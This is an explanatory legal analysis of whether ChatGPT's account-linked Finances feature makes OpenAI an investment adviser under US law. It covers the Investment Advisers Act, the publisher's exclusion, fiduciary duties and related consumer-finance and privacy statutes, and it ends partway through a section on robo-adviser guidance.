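# How US rules apply to ChatGPT's personalized financial advice

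## What does ChatGPT's finance feature do, and which laws might apply?

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. About 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Since 15 May 2026, a growing share of its users in the United States have been able to connect their bank, card, loan and investment accounts to it and ask questions about their own money. The feature, called Finances, can draft a budget, explain a credit score or break down a portfolio by type of asset. People have otherwise used financial advisers, credit counselors and budgeting apps for this work.

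No single US law covers that work. Separate provisions cover advice about investments, other consumer financial services, the privacy and security of financial records, and a person's right to obtain those records. Congress wrote the oldest in 1940 and the newest in 2010, without chatbots in mind. Much of the difficulty is deciding which ones apply to Finances.

People were asking ChatGPT about money well before they could link an account. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were asking about budgets, investments and plans for the future when the feature launched. That figure counts everyone who asks about money, whether or not they have linked an account. Until May, ChatGPT based its answers on general knowledge and whatever users typed in.

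### From a bank login to an answer

A user who wants to save a little more over the next few months opens Finances from the ChatGPT sidebar, or types "@Finances, connect my accounts" into a conversation. ChatGPT then sends the user to Plaid, a data aggregator. Data aggregators fetch consumers' account data from banks and pass it to apps, so OpenAI doesn't have to build a separate connection to every bank. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and more than 9,000 apps and services use those connections, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*. The user signs in, picks the institutions to connect and returns to ChatGPT.

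Syncing then takes a few minutes, or in rare cases several hours. Part of that time is spent sorting transactions into categories, which is difficult because the descriptions on bank statements are often cryptic. *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, by Plaid's chief technology officer, Will Robinson (2026), describes a model that Plaid trained on de-identified transactions from across its network to identify the merchant and purpose of each payment. Robinson says it classifies income 48% more accurately than Plaid's earlier results.

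Mistakes can enter at this stage, before ChatGPT writes its answer. A spending total may be wrong if the software counts a transfer, a card payment or a reimbursement as spending. The user can ask ChatGPT which transactions it included and have it reclassify the wrong ones, but this helps only if the user notices the mistake. Data may also be missing, because some institutions share balances but withhold transaction history, investment holdings or interest rates.

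A dashboard then shows, depending on the accounts, spending by category, upcoming bills, subscriptions, net worth, the split of a portfolio between stocks, bonds, funds, cash and crypto, and the day's change in the value of each stock holding. The user can also tell ChatGPT details the accounts don't show, such as a debt to a parent or a plan to buy a car early next year. ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" and use them in later conversations about money. The user can view or delete them.

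For its launch, OpenAI published two replies to the same request for a savings plan, one without linked accounts and one with them. The first gives advice that would suit almost anybody, such as choosing a target, canceling subscriptions, waiting 48 hours before a large purchase and automatically moving $75 a week into savings. The second uses the user's $110,000 salary and spending between 1 February and 9 May, including about $1,620 on dining and drinks, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transportation. It proposes monthly caps of $450, $300 and $400 on those three categories, a weekly grocery target and a small cut in subscriptions, for an estimated total saving of about $705 a month. It recommends setting up an automatic transfer of $500 a month and treating the rest as a stretch goal.

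That reply is far more useful than the first and easier to check, but its arithmetic is wrong. It estimates that capping dining and shopping would save $150 to $250 a month each. Dining at $1,620 over a little more than three months comes to about $500 a month, so a $450 cap would save about $50. Shopping comes to about $390 a month, so a $300 cap would save about $90. By the same arithmetic, the whole plan would free roughly $300 a month, less than half of the reply's estimate. (This is a demonstration, and a user whose spending had been rising would save more than these averages suggest.) Such an error could do more harm here than in a general list of tips, because a person might schedule a $500 transfer based on it.

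OpenAI tested the feature before release. It worked with more than 50 finance professionals on an internal benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines expert grades for quality with a measure of accuracy, so 79 does not mean that 79% of answers were right.

### What ChatGPT can read, and what it cannot do

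ChatGPT receives balances, transactions, investments and liabilities from linked accounts through Plaid. It does not receive full account numbers and cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change retirement contributions, open or close an account, or file a tax return, so the user has to carry out any suggestion it makes. OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days after the user disconnects an account, and the user's ordinary ChatGPT settings control whether conversations are used to train models.

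Users link credit reports separately from banks, and can link either one without the other. To link a credit report, the user fills in a form from Experian, a credit bureau, and authorizes it to send OpenAI the report and a credit score, which then update monthly.

These limits apply to Finances, not to all of ChatGPT. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, a separate product that lets its agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) pay for purchases once the user approves. Wallet started with Pro subscribers in the US. Because OpenAI offers both products, it is closer to acting on its own suggestions than the read-only rule alone would imply.

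### The rollout, and the rivals

OpenAI first previewed Finances on 15 May, on the web and iPhones, for subscribers to Pro, its most expensive plan. Pro cost $200 a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. OpenAI extended the feature to Plus subscribers and Android phones on 25 June according to the launch page, or 26 June according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. It added Experian credit scores on 21 September, at first for Plus and Pro. On 2 October it started to extend Finances to the Free plan and to Go, its low-cost subscription, and by mid-November its help page listed all four plans as eligible. The Mac desktop app gained the feature on 12 November, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026).

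The model behind the answers has changed too. On 7 October OpenAI began moving paying users' ordinary ChatGPT conversations to GPT-6 Sol, and planned to start moving Free and Go users to GPT-6 Luna the next day. These are the general chat defaults, and the release notes don't list a separate one for Finances. So the May benchmark scores are probably for models that most users of the feature no longer get.

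About a month before the launch, OpenAI acquired Hiro Finance, a startup with an AI financial planning tool, although a spokesperson said that work on the feature had begun before the acquisition, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)*. Roughly six months before that, OpenAI had bought Roi, an investment app. The AI search company Perplexity added its own Plaid link for bank, card and brokerage accounts on 14 May, a day before OpenAI.

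Google's Gemini can analyze spending through Google Wallet, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. Anthropic's version followed on 5 November. Like Finances, it runs through Plaid and is read-only, but *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) lists only bank and card accounts and says the product "isn't designed to give investment advice". Finances also connects to brokerage accounts and invites users to ask about them. Securities law may therefore apply quite differently to the two products, even though they look similar to users.

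### Why linking an account changes the legal question

In November Shannon Reid, president of the US wealth management firm Osaic, said there was "no way" she would give an "unregulated AI tool" her bank details, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*. "Unregulated" is too strong, or at least premature, because a US law can cover a chatbot without mentioning chatbots. Whether a law applies depends on what the company does, for whom, and whether it is paid.

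Linked data affects whom the advice is for. A newspaper column on the merits of cheap index funds gives every reader the same words, and the law on investment advice makes an exception, usually known as the publisher's exclusion, for genuine, general and regular publications. ChatGPT without linked data already differs from a newspaper because it writes a new reply for each person, but much of what it writes would serve anyone who asked. A user who has linked a brokerage account, however, might ask how the portfolio is allocated, which is one of OpenAI's own sample questions, and then ask whether too much of it is in one company's shares. The reply would concern one person's particular investments and be useless to anyone else, so it is hard to call it general information.

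With account linking, OpenAI now offers personal answers as part of the product, and a regulator or court would find that harder to overlook than a few users pasting in their brokerage statements. Users could already do that before 15 May, and some surely did, so linking did not create a new kind of conversation. But a user who pastes in a statement makes a general tool personal once, on their own initiative. OpenAI now asks for the data, keeps it current, stores the user's goals alongside it and promotes the resulting guidance as "more personal and complete".

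But advice can be personal without being regulated, especially by the securities agency. The $705 savings plan is very personal, yet it mentions no investment. A security is a stock, bond, fund share or similar investment. Checking accounts, grocery budgets and ordinary consumer loans are not securities, and advice about them falls under different rules, enforced by a different agency.

The Next Web writes that a human financial adviser has a legal obligation, called a fiduciary duty, to act in the client's best interest, and that ChatGPT does not. This matches how OpenAI presents the product. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser. But as a statement of law, the claim assumes the answer. Whether a company owes this duty depends first on whether it meets a statutory definition, and a company can't settle that just by describing itself.

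### The laws and the agencies

Four bodies of law matter most. For each, the table gives the main federal statute, the agency responsible for it, and the question to settle before applying the statute to Finances.

| Body of law | Main statute | Agency | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities advice | Investment Advisers Act of 1940 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Is OpenAI paid to be in the business of advising others about securities, and if so, does an exclusion such as the publisher's exclusion apply? |
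| Other financial advice | Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Does OpenAI offer a consumer financial product or service, which would make it a "covered person", and is any of its conduct unfair, deceptive or abusive? |
| Data privacy and security | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and CFPB, for companies that are not banks | Does OpenAI count as a financial institution, and if so, how must it protect and limit the use of linked account data? |
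| Data access | Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | CFPB | Must a bank send a customer's data to an app that the customer chooses, and on what terms? |

The FTC also polices unfair and deceptive conduct by businesses in general, so a company that the financial statutes don't cover is still subject to federal law. States have their own regulators too, such as the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms there.

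A single answer from ChatGPT can fall under several rows of the table. Suppose a user with $10,000 to spare asks whether to pay off a credit card, leave the money in savings or buy an index fund. The card and the savings account are consumer finance products and the fund is a security, so the answer could concern both the CFPB and the SEC. Privacy law may govern the account balances ChatGPT read to write it. ChatGPT could read those balances only because the bank released the data to Plaid, and whether a bank must do so is a question about the bank's duties more than OpenAI's. It also matters who pays for a recommendation, because OpenAI carries advertising in ChatGPT and plans to let users apply for credit cards through the software company Intuit. A human adviser would face the same overlap, but would usually know which license covered which part of the conversation. In Finances, a user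 can move from one body of law to another mid-sentence, and the screen may not show it.

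## Is ChatGPT an investment adviser under US law?

The Investment Advisers Act applies to people and companies, so the question is whether running Finances makes OpenAI an investment adviser. It probably does, at least when a paying user asks what to do with the investments in a linked account and ChatGPT recommends something. The case is weaker for people who use Finances for free, and there is hardly a case when the conversation is only about budgets.

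That is a prediction based on a 1940 statute, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about newsletters and a 1987 staff paper about financial planners.

Section 202(a)(11) of the *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* defines an investment adviser as any person who, "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others", directly or through publications, about the value of securities or whether to invest in, buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues analyses or reports on securities. The Act excludes banks, newspapers and a few others. A company that meets the definition and fits no exclusion must register, unless an exemption applies, and owes its clients a fiduciary duty.

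Regulators split the definition into three elements: advice about securities, being in the business of giving it, and compensation. Their fullest account is the SEC's *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants*, a 1987 release that lawyers cite as IA-1092. SEC staff wrote it with state securities regulators to address whether financial planners were advisers when investments were only part of the plans they drew up. These planners collected a family's assets, debts, savings and goals, then drew up a program that might cover insurance, a retirement account, the amount to keep in savings and some investments. Finances does roughly the same thing without a human planner.

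IA-1092 is the staff's opinion and does not bind courts. But courts give it substantial deference, according to *Regulation of Investment Advisers by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Plaze, 2018), an outline by a former deputy director of the SEC division that oversees advisers. In *U.S. v. Miller* (2016), a fraud case, an appeals court followed the release because it found the reasoning persuasive. The Supreme Court ended a stronger form of deference to agencies in 2024 but still allows deference based on persuasive reasoning, so a judge would probably still start from IA-1092.

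Miller also argued that he could not be an adviser because he had never registered as one. The court rejected this and his other arguments (ThinkAdvisor, 2016). OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not registered would probably fail as a defense too.

### Advice about securities

A recommendation to buy a named share is clearly advice about securities. SEC staff also count less specific advice. Plaze lists advice about market trends, choosing another adviser, and dividing money between types of asset, as well as a selective list of securities with no comment on any of them. Advice on whether to hold securities or something else, such as coins or real estate, also counts, but advice only about coins, precious metals, commodities or real estate does not.

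Advice about securities can arise in ordinary conversations about savings. If someone asks whether to leave $10,000 in the bank or put it into an index fund, and ChatGPT recommends the bank, the reply is arguably advice about securities. It doesn't recommend a security, but it compares one, the index fund, with an alternative.

The Act covers advice from software as well as advice from people. As Plaze notes, this includes advice that a website produces with algorithms, which is why robo-advisers register.

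OpenAI's better argument is that much of what Finances displays is information rather than advice. In a 1992 letter to Media General Financial Services, which Plaze summarizes, SEC staff said that a report on securities is not advice if its raw information is readily available to the public, its categories are not highly selective, and its presentation does not suggest buying, holding or selling. They added that a report meets the last condition when the customer chooses the search criteria.

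The letter doesn't fit Finances exactly, since a user's holdings are private. But organizing someone's own records seems, if anything, further from advice than screening stocks. When a user asks "How is my portfolio allocated?" and ChatGPT answers with percentages, OpenAI can reasonably say that the user directed a tool to look something up.

The trouble is that OpenAI invites other questions as well. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) lists the samples that OpenAI supplied at launch, and one of them is "What's the biggest risk in my portfolio?" The user has chosen the topic there and nothing else. ChatGPT has to decide what counts as a risk, which holdings carry it and which one is worst. Somebody who asks a stock screener for every share with a dividend yield above 4% has supplied the criterion; somebody who asks about the biggest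 risk wants ChatGPT to supply it. (Clients direct human advisers in the same loose sense, by asking them things.)

### Being in the business

According to SEC staff, a company can be in the business of advising on securities in any of three ways. It can present itself as an investment adviser or as a provider of investment advice. It can receive a clearly definable charge for advice about securities, or a payment that depends on the client following the advice. Or it can give specific investment advice more often than in "rare, isolated and non-periodic instances". Advice does not have to be its main business or make up any particular share of it.

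OpenAI probably has the stronger argument that it does not hold itself out as an investment adviser. SEC staff have looked at whether a person advertises as an investment adviser or financial planner, or otherwise lets it be known that they will take on advisory clients. OpenAI uses neither title, and its help page lists acting as a user's investment adviser among the things ChatGPT cannot do. However, a regulator could cite the same page's offer to help with "Reviewing your portfolio allocation".

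The frequency of specific advice is a much bigger problem for the company, because IA-1092 counts even fairly general advice as specific. Specific advice includes a recommendation, analysis or report about particular securities or a particular category of securities, and the staff's examples of categories include mutual funds and medical technology stocks. Telling a client to put certain percentages into high-yield bonds and growth stock funds also counts, but a general suggestion to spread money across securities, life insurance and tangible assets does not. So "put 60% in stock funds and 40% in bond funds" is specific advice, although it names no fund.

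How often does ChatGPT say such things? The test looks at everything the company does, so conversations outside Finances count too. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. If one in a thousand of them received one specific answer a month, that would be 200,000 answers, and it would be hard to call them rare or isolated. (The one in a thousand is an assumption, though it seems more likely to be too low than too high.)

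OpenAI could reply that the share of ChatGPT's conversations involving investment advice matters more than their number. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that writes emails and code, explains homework, and occasionally gets a question about a fund. *Zinn v. Parrish* (1981) gives this argument some support. In that case, an appeals court held that a football player's agent who had also handled some investment matters was not in the business of investment advice, because the investment transactions were isolated and incidental to a contract whose main purpose was to negotiate with football teams.

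ChatGPT's investment answers may be incidental to the rest of what it does, but they are not isolated. The Investment Advisers Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is solely incidental to their profession, and brokers on similar terms. SEC staff apply the professional exclusion only to the listed occupations. Engineers are listed, but OpenAI's would struggle to show that portfolio advice is incidental to engineering. If a court excused OpenAI because investment advice is a small part of what ChatGPT does, it would come close to adding an exclusion that Congress left out. The SEC has more freedom, since the Act lets it exclude other persons by rule or order.

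OpenAI also could not solve the problem by making only the Finances page cautious. In IA-1092, the SEC staff considered a planner who gives generic advice as a planner and then specific advice while acting for a broker or an insurer. They looked at both activities together and concluded that the planner was in the business of giving investment advice. Users can ask about their linked accounts in any ordinary ChatGPT conversation, so changing one page would leave most of the product unchanged.

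### Is a subscription compensation? Is advertising?

The Act doesn't define compensation. The staff reads it as "any economic benefit," including a fee that relates to the total services rendered, and the Eleventh Circuit adopted that reading in *U.S. v. Ogale* (2010). The court rejected Ogale's argument that he received no compensation because the only money he received was misappropriated from investors.

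In *U.S. v. Elliott* (1995), the same court also rejected the idea that a client must pay a separate fee for advice. The defendants had received sales commissions and had mixed clients' money with other funds, according to *Observations on Judicial Approaches to Discerning Investment Adviser Status* (2015). Plaze adds that a payment can count even if it only covers the adviser's costs or comes from someone other than the person who gets the advice.

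On that reading, a ChatGPT subscription is compensation, because the subscriber pays one price for a bundle of services that includes answers about investments.

The argument that OpenAI receives compensation for advice was even simpler in May, when only Pro subscribers, at $200 a month, could link accounts. Someone who upgraded to use Finances was paying for Finances. Since October, OpenAI has been extending the feature to the Free plan, so it is harder to argue that any part of a Plus or Pro fee pays for it. This would not matter to SEC staff, who count a fee for the total services as compensation. It might matter to a judge who read the statute without relying on the staff's interpretation, because the statute refers to advising "for compensation", and a subscriber who could have had the advice for free is arguably paying for something else.

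Whether OpenAI is compensated for advising free users is a closer question. These users pay nothing, but advertisers pay OpenAI, and it doesn't matter who pays. A free newspaper funded by advertising is presumably compensated in the same sense, which may be one reason publishers need their own exclusion.

However, the courts that read "compensation" broadly were dealing with people whose benefit came from their clients' investments. Ogale spent investors' money. In *SEC v. Fife* (2002), which Plaze also cites, the defendant understood that he would earn a commission if the investment succeeded. A shoe company that buys an ad beside an answer about index funds has not paid anyone to advise the reader on index funds, and OpenAI would earn the same if the answer were about marathons. Truly free advice has probably always been outside the law. According to an Illinois research report that the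 SEC's counsel gave to senators in 1940, state statutes seemed to exempt unpaid advice, apparently because regulating it looked impracticable.

The connection would be closer if a brokerage or fund company bought the ad. The Next Web reported that OpenAI switched from charging advertisers per thousand views to charging them per click within ten weeks of introducing ads. If such an ad appeared beside a reply about a user's portfolio, OpenAI would earn money when the user clicked through to act on the subject of the advice, which starts to resemble the commission in *Fife*. A regulator might even argue that the conversations themselves are an "economic benefit" because OpenAI can use them to train its models if the user's settings allow it, though that would stretch the phrase considerably.

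This matters less if OpenAI is already an adviser because of its paying users. The dispute over the Free plan would then be about whether its users are clients too.

### The publisher's exclusion

Even if OpenAI meets all three elements, the Act may not cover it. A newsletter that sells stock picks also meets them, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that such a newsletter can still fall outside the Act.

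Christopher Lowe ran a small investment advisory firm in New York. After he was convicted of, among other things, misappropriating a client's funds and stealing from a bank, the SEC revoked the firm's registration and barred him from working with any adviser. He kept selling newsletters that recommended buying, selling or holding particular stocks. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part sided with Lowe, three of them for a different reason from the other five.

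To qualify for the exclusion, a newspaper, magazine or financial publication must be "bona fide" and "of general and regular circulation". Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, read "bona fide" as genuine, meaning disinterested commentary rather than promotion, and applied it to the publication, not the publisher's character. He considered Lowe's publication "regular" because its issues were not timed to market events, even though Lowe had promised two a month and published only eight in fifteen months. Above all, Stevens concluded from the history of the Act that Congress meant to regulate "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Advice that names particular stocks is not personalized if every subscriber receives the same text.

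Stevens put a limit on this exclusion that creates a difficulty for OpenAI. The exclusion holds, at least presumptively, while communications "remain entirely impersonal". In a footnote, he said the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' funds, that they had delegated decisions about their accounts to him, or that there had been "individualized, investment-related interactions" between them. OpenAI has no such authority, and nobody has delegated such decisions to it. But Finances offers individualized interaction about investments to anyone who links a brokerage account.

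Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. The trial court let him keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. He did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personalized advice at the U.S. Supreme Court, so the justices never ruled on it. A chatbot that answers a person's question about their own holdings is much more like the hotline than the newsletter.

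General answers fit the exclusion better, but still awkwardly. ChatGPT gives roughly the same explanation of an index fund to anybody, and none of the dangers of a personal relationship arise. Yet each reply has one reader and appears when that reader asks for it, perhaps during a market crash, so it is hard to call it a publication of general and regular circulation. The rule's purpose helps OpenAI more than its wording does, because Stevens was worried about tipsters who time their bulletins to the market, whereas ChatGPT's users choose when to ask.

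A company can be a publisher in some of its activities and an adviser in others. In 1940, the Illinois report suggested that a publisher who also gave specialized advice to individual clients might be subject to regulation for that advice. Protection for ChatGPT's general explanations would not extend to its comments on a linked portfolio.

A later case, *SEC v. Park* (2000), involved a service that sat between a newsletter and an adviser. The defendant, who called himself Tokyo Joe, sold stock picks online through emails and a chat room. The SEC accused him of taking undisclosed compensation to promote a company's stock, falsifying his track record and lying about his own trades. He replied that he gave no personalized advice and so was not an adviser. A federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case, and Park later settled. The ruling shows that a service of that kind can fall under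 the Act. But it is limited evidence about personalization, because *Lowe* protects only disinterested commentary and Park's alleged touting would have disqualified him from the exclusion anyway.

In *Weiss Research* (2006), the SEC treated a newsletter publisher as an adviser because of its "auto-trading" program, which sent signals to a broker that then traded automatically in subscribers' accounts. The personal element was in how the recommendations were carried out. With Finances, ChatGPT cannot place a trade, but it can read the user's portfolio before it answers, so the personal element is in the content of the advice, which mattered most in *Lowe*.

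### No power to trade, and the freedom to speak

ChatGPT's inability to trade is a real safeguard, and OpenAI might emphasize it, but the Act's definition of an investment adviser doesn't require the power to trade. When the SEC studied the profession in the 1930s, it distinguished firms with discretionary powers, which could buy and sell for a client, from firms that could only recommend. Only about a third of the firms it surveyed had discretion, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Lowe*. Congress considered that study when it wrote the Act and covered both kinds of firm. A defense based on lack of discretion would have excused most of the firms in the study.

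The First Amendment raises a more serious problem, because a registration requirement makes people get the government's permission before giving certain opinions, and American courts are generally hostile to that. The majority in *Lowe* read the statute narrowly partly to avoid deciding the constitutional question. Justice White, joined by two others, thought the statute did cover Lowe's newsletters but that stopping him from publishing them was unconstitutional.

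White therefore drew the line between regulating a profession and restricting speech at what he called a "personal nexus". Someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and purports to exercise judgment for that client, in light of the client's circumstances, is practicing a profession, which the government may license as it does law or medicine. White treated advice given without exercising judgment for any particular person as simply speech. He saw nothing unconstitutional in pursuing unregistered people who give personal investment advice for pay. Even Lowe's side accepted that the government could regulate person-to-person communication in a commercial setting more strictly than speech in a public forum.

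A general ChatGPT reply about index funds looks like protected speech, if a chatbot's output is speech at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared to hold at an early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. A reply about a user's linked portfolio looks much more like the practice of a profession as Justice White described it. The Act covers robo-advisers, even though they could argue, as OpenAI could about ChatGPT, that the software exercises no judgment and that no employee ever sees the user's accounts.

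White's test is not settled law. It comes from a concurrence that three justices signed, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) a majority of the Supreme Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. The majority still allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. OpenAI could argue that a read-only chatbot produces only words and engages in no conduct. But the same is true of a human adviser who recommends investments and never trades, so if the argument succeeded, it would put the registration of those advisers in doubt too. A judge would probably look hard for a narrower way to decide the case. The argument is also much stronger against a licensing rule than against a ban on fraud, which White was willing to apply even to newsletters.

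### Four prompts, one evening

A hypothetical Plus subscriber has $200,000 in a linked brokerage account: $90,000 in her employer's shares, $80,000 in a stock index fund and $30,000 in cash. She asks ChatGPT four questions in a row. The table applies the SEC staff's reading to each, assuming ChatGPT answers directly.

| Prompt | Advice about securities? | Specific investment advice? | Compensation? | Would the publisher's exclusion help? |
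|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is an index fund? | No, if the reply only explains | No | Yes, the subscription | Perhaps, but OpenAI shouldn't need it |
| Where can I cut spending? | No | No | Yes | OpenAI doesn't need it |
| Is my portfolio too risky? | Yes | Yes, once the reply analyzes her holdings | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Should I sell this fund and buy that one? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |

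OpenAI receives compensation for every reply, because the user's monthly fee covers all of them. If she were on the Free plan, compensation would be equally doubtful for every reply.

The explanation of an index fund is about a security, but it doesn't cover what one is worth or whether she should buy it. ChatGPT could easily add that most people do better with index funds than with individual stocks. That would be a view on a whole category of securities and probably advice under the staff's definition, though newspapers publish this kind of advice every week.

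The spending question gets the most personal answer so far, and ChatGPT might read months of her card payments to write it. The answer still isn't investment advice, because groceries and streaming services aren't securities. But the conversation could move into investment advice without her noticing. On its help page, OpenAI says ChatGPT can help users think through "moving idle cash into a higher-yield account." A money market account is a bank deposit, but a money market fund is a security, and the staff include money market funds in their examples of specific investment advice.

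Her question about risk moves the conversation into advice about securities, and probably specific advice, though that depends on what ChatGPT writes. "Your employer's shares are 45% of the account" is arithmetic, and OpenAI can fairly argue, based on the Media General letter, that it is only information. "That is too much in one company, especially the one that pays your salary, so consider selling some" analyzes a specific security and makes a recommendation. Most people who ask whether a portfolio is too risky want the second reply and would be annoyed if a chatbot always stopped at the first.

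In the last question, she asks whether to sell one security and buy another, which is exactly the kind of advice Congress described in 1940. Suppose her present fund charges 0.50% a year and a rival that tracks the same index charges 0.05%. On $80,000, that is $400 a year against $40. If ChatGPT only compares the two fees because she asked it to, OpenAI can again say that she chose the criteria and the figures are public. Once ChatGPT adds "so yes, switch", it has given investment advice. The advice may be good, subject to any tax on the sale, but the definition has no exception for good advice.

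The "in the business" element depends on how regularly ChatGPT gives advice. If it gave one verdict like this a year, OpenAI could call it rare and isolated, but regularly giving the same kind of reply to many users is a business activity. OpenAI has some control over this. It could train ChatGPT to report fees and percentages but decline to give a verdict, in every conversation and not only in Finances. Anthropic took a partial step by leaving brokerage accounts out of its own product, while OpenAI chose to connect them and to suggest that users ask about the biggest risk in their portfolio.

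### State law

States also regulate investment advisers. About 40 did when the SEC staff and the state regulators' association wrote IA-1092, typically under laws substantially similar to the federal Act. They wrote it together to interpret the federal and state laws in the same way. *Lowe* has also influenced state law. For instance, the Maine Legislature included a note on the definition of investment adviser in a securities bill, and the note quotes the decision's passage on personalized advice.

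Whether an investment adviser registers with the SEC or with state regulators depends mainly on how much client money it manages, and large managers register with the SEC. OpenAI manages none, so it would ordinarily register with the states. However, it might qualify for SEC registration under the exception for firms that would otherwise have to register in 15 or more states, or the one for some firms that advise through an interactive website.

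Registering with the SEC would not end state oversight altogether, because states can still pursue fraud by federally registered advisers. A reassuring letter from SEC staff would not bind the states, since such letters are informal advice without the force of law, as Plaze points out. A state regulator that interpreted the same definition differently could therefore bring its own case.

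## What would an adviser owe its clients, and could a chatbot deliver it?

If a regulator or court decided that OpenAI is an investment adviser, OpenAI would first have to file Form ADV, the public registration form, and give clients a brochure based on part of it. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) says that an adviser must use the brochure to describe its methods of analysis and explain the material risks of each significant strategy. A firm that picks shares by their price-to-earnings ratio can do that in a paragraph, but OpenAI would have to describe how a language model gets from a list of holdings to "consider selling some", which nobody can yet explain in much detail.

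As a registered adviser, OpenAI would also have to keep its written communications about recommendations, generally for five years under SEC rules, whereas ChatGPT users can delete a conversation at any time. OpenAI could store a separate copy for SEC examiners, but it would then have to tell users that deleting a chat does not delete every copy.

Its advertising would change too. The SEC's marketing rule forbids registered advisers to make untrue statements of material fact in advertisements, and it allows testimonials only with prominent disclosures. As Thomson Reuters explains, these include whether the person is a client, whether the firm paid for the testimonial, and any material conflict of interest. On its launch page for Finances, OpenAI quotes a psychologist, Richard Sohn, who found that connecting accounts "helped me figure out how to pay off our mortgage". OpenAI presents Sohn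 as one of its Pro "community testers" but does not disclose whether testers received anything in return. A registered adviser would have to add that. (A mortgage is not a security, so OpenAI might argue that this quotation has nothing to do with investment advice.)

Much smaller firms manage all this. The fiduciary duty would be harder, because it concerns the quality of the advice.

### A duty OpenAI could shape but not refuse

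The Investment Advisers Act never defines an adviser's duty to its clients. Courts and the SEC derive it from the Act's ban on fraud and divide it into loyalty and care. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must either eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Advertising beside investment advice could easily create such a conflict. The SEC says the duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best execution of trades if the adviser chooses the broker, and monitoring the client's situation as often as the relationship calls for. ChatGPT places no trades in linked accounts, so the best execution obligation would not apply to OpenAI.

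An adviser would have to make a reasonable inquiry before advising the subscriber with $90,000 of her $200,000 account in her employer's shares to sell. The inquiry would cover her financial situation, her goals, her investment experience and how well she understands finance. Linked account data covers much of her financial situation, probably better than a form she fills in from memory, but little of the rest. For a comprehensive plan, the SEC would generally also expect an adviser to know her marital status, tax status and insurance policies. Her bank transactions may show a salary and a mortgage payment without showing that her husband works for the same company, or that selling the shares would bring a large tax bill. A human adviser would ask about these things, and ChatGPT can too. It can also save the answers as financial memories, so this part of the duty seems well within its reach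 if OpenAI trains it to ask before it recommends.

The adviser must then reasonably believe, after a reasonable investigation of the investment, that the advice suits her. Cost matters, but picking the cheapest product is not enough to meet this duty. Switching to the cheaper index fund would save her $360 a year, but an adviser would still have to consider the rest of her portfolio and what the switch would cost her. The SEC expects advisers to scrutinize risky products more closely. For example, it says leveraged and inverse funds, which multiply or reverse a market's daily moves, may not suit ordinary investors without a specific short-term goal. If such a fund does suit a client, the adviser would have to monitor it daily. A chatbot that only responds to questions could not do that, so OpenAI would have to either make ChatGPT decline to recommend these funds or build a system to monitor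 them.

How much monitoring she would otherwise be owed depends on the kind of relationship she has with her adviser. According to the SEC, an adviser with an ongoing relationship and a regular fee based on the client's assets has a relatively extensive duty to monitor, while one who draws up a single plan for a single fee is unlikely to have any. A ChatGPT subscription falls somewhere between the two. She pays a monthly fee that isn't based on her assets, and ChatGPT responds only when she asks it something, but OpenAI keeps her data current and stores her goals. If her employer's shares fell by a third in August, she might reasonably wonder why ChatGPT showed the fall on her dashboard without any reminder of the advice it gave her in May.

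An adviser and client may agree on the scope of their relationship, including how often the adviser will check the portfolio, if the adviser fully discloses the limits and the client gives informed consent. OpenAI could therefore agree to answer only questions about allocation and fees, and only when asked. It could not use an agreement to remove its fiduciary duty altogether. The SEC treats a contract term that disclaims fiduciary status as inconsistent with the Act, so if OpenAI were an adviser, the statement on its help page that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary would have no effect on that duty.

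### How software already does it

For years, the SEC has applied the same fiduciary duty to robo-advisers as to human advisers. A typical robo-adviser uses a client's answers to an online questionnaire to choose a portfolio of funds, then manages the account. In February 2017, SEC staff published suggestions on how robo-advisers can comply, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints in full. Staff guidance has no legal force, but this is the closest thing robo-advisers have to a compliance manual.

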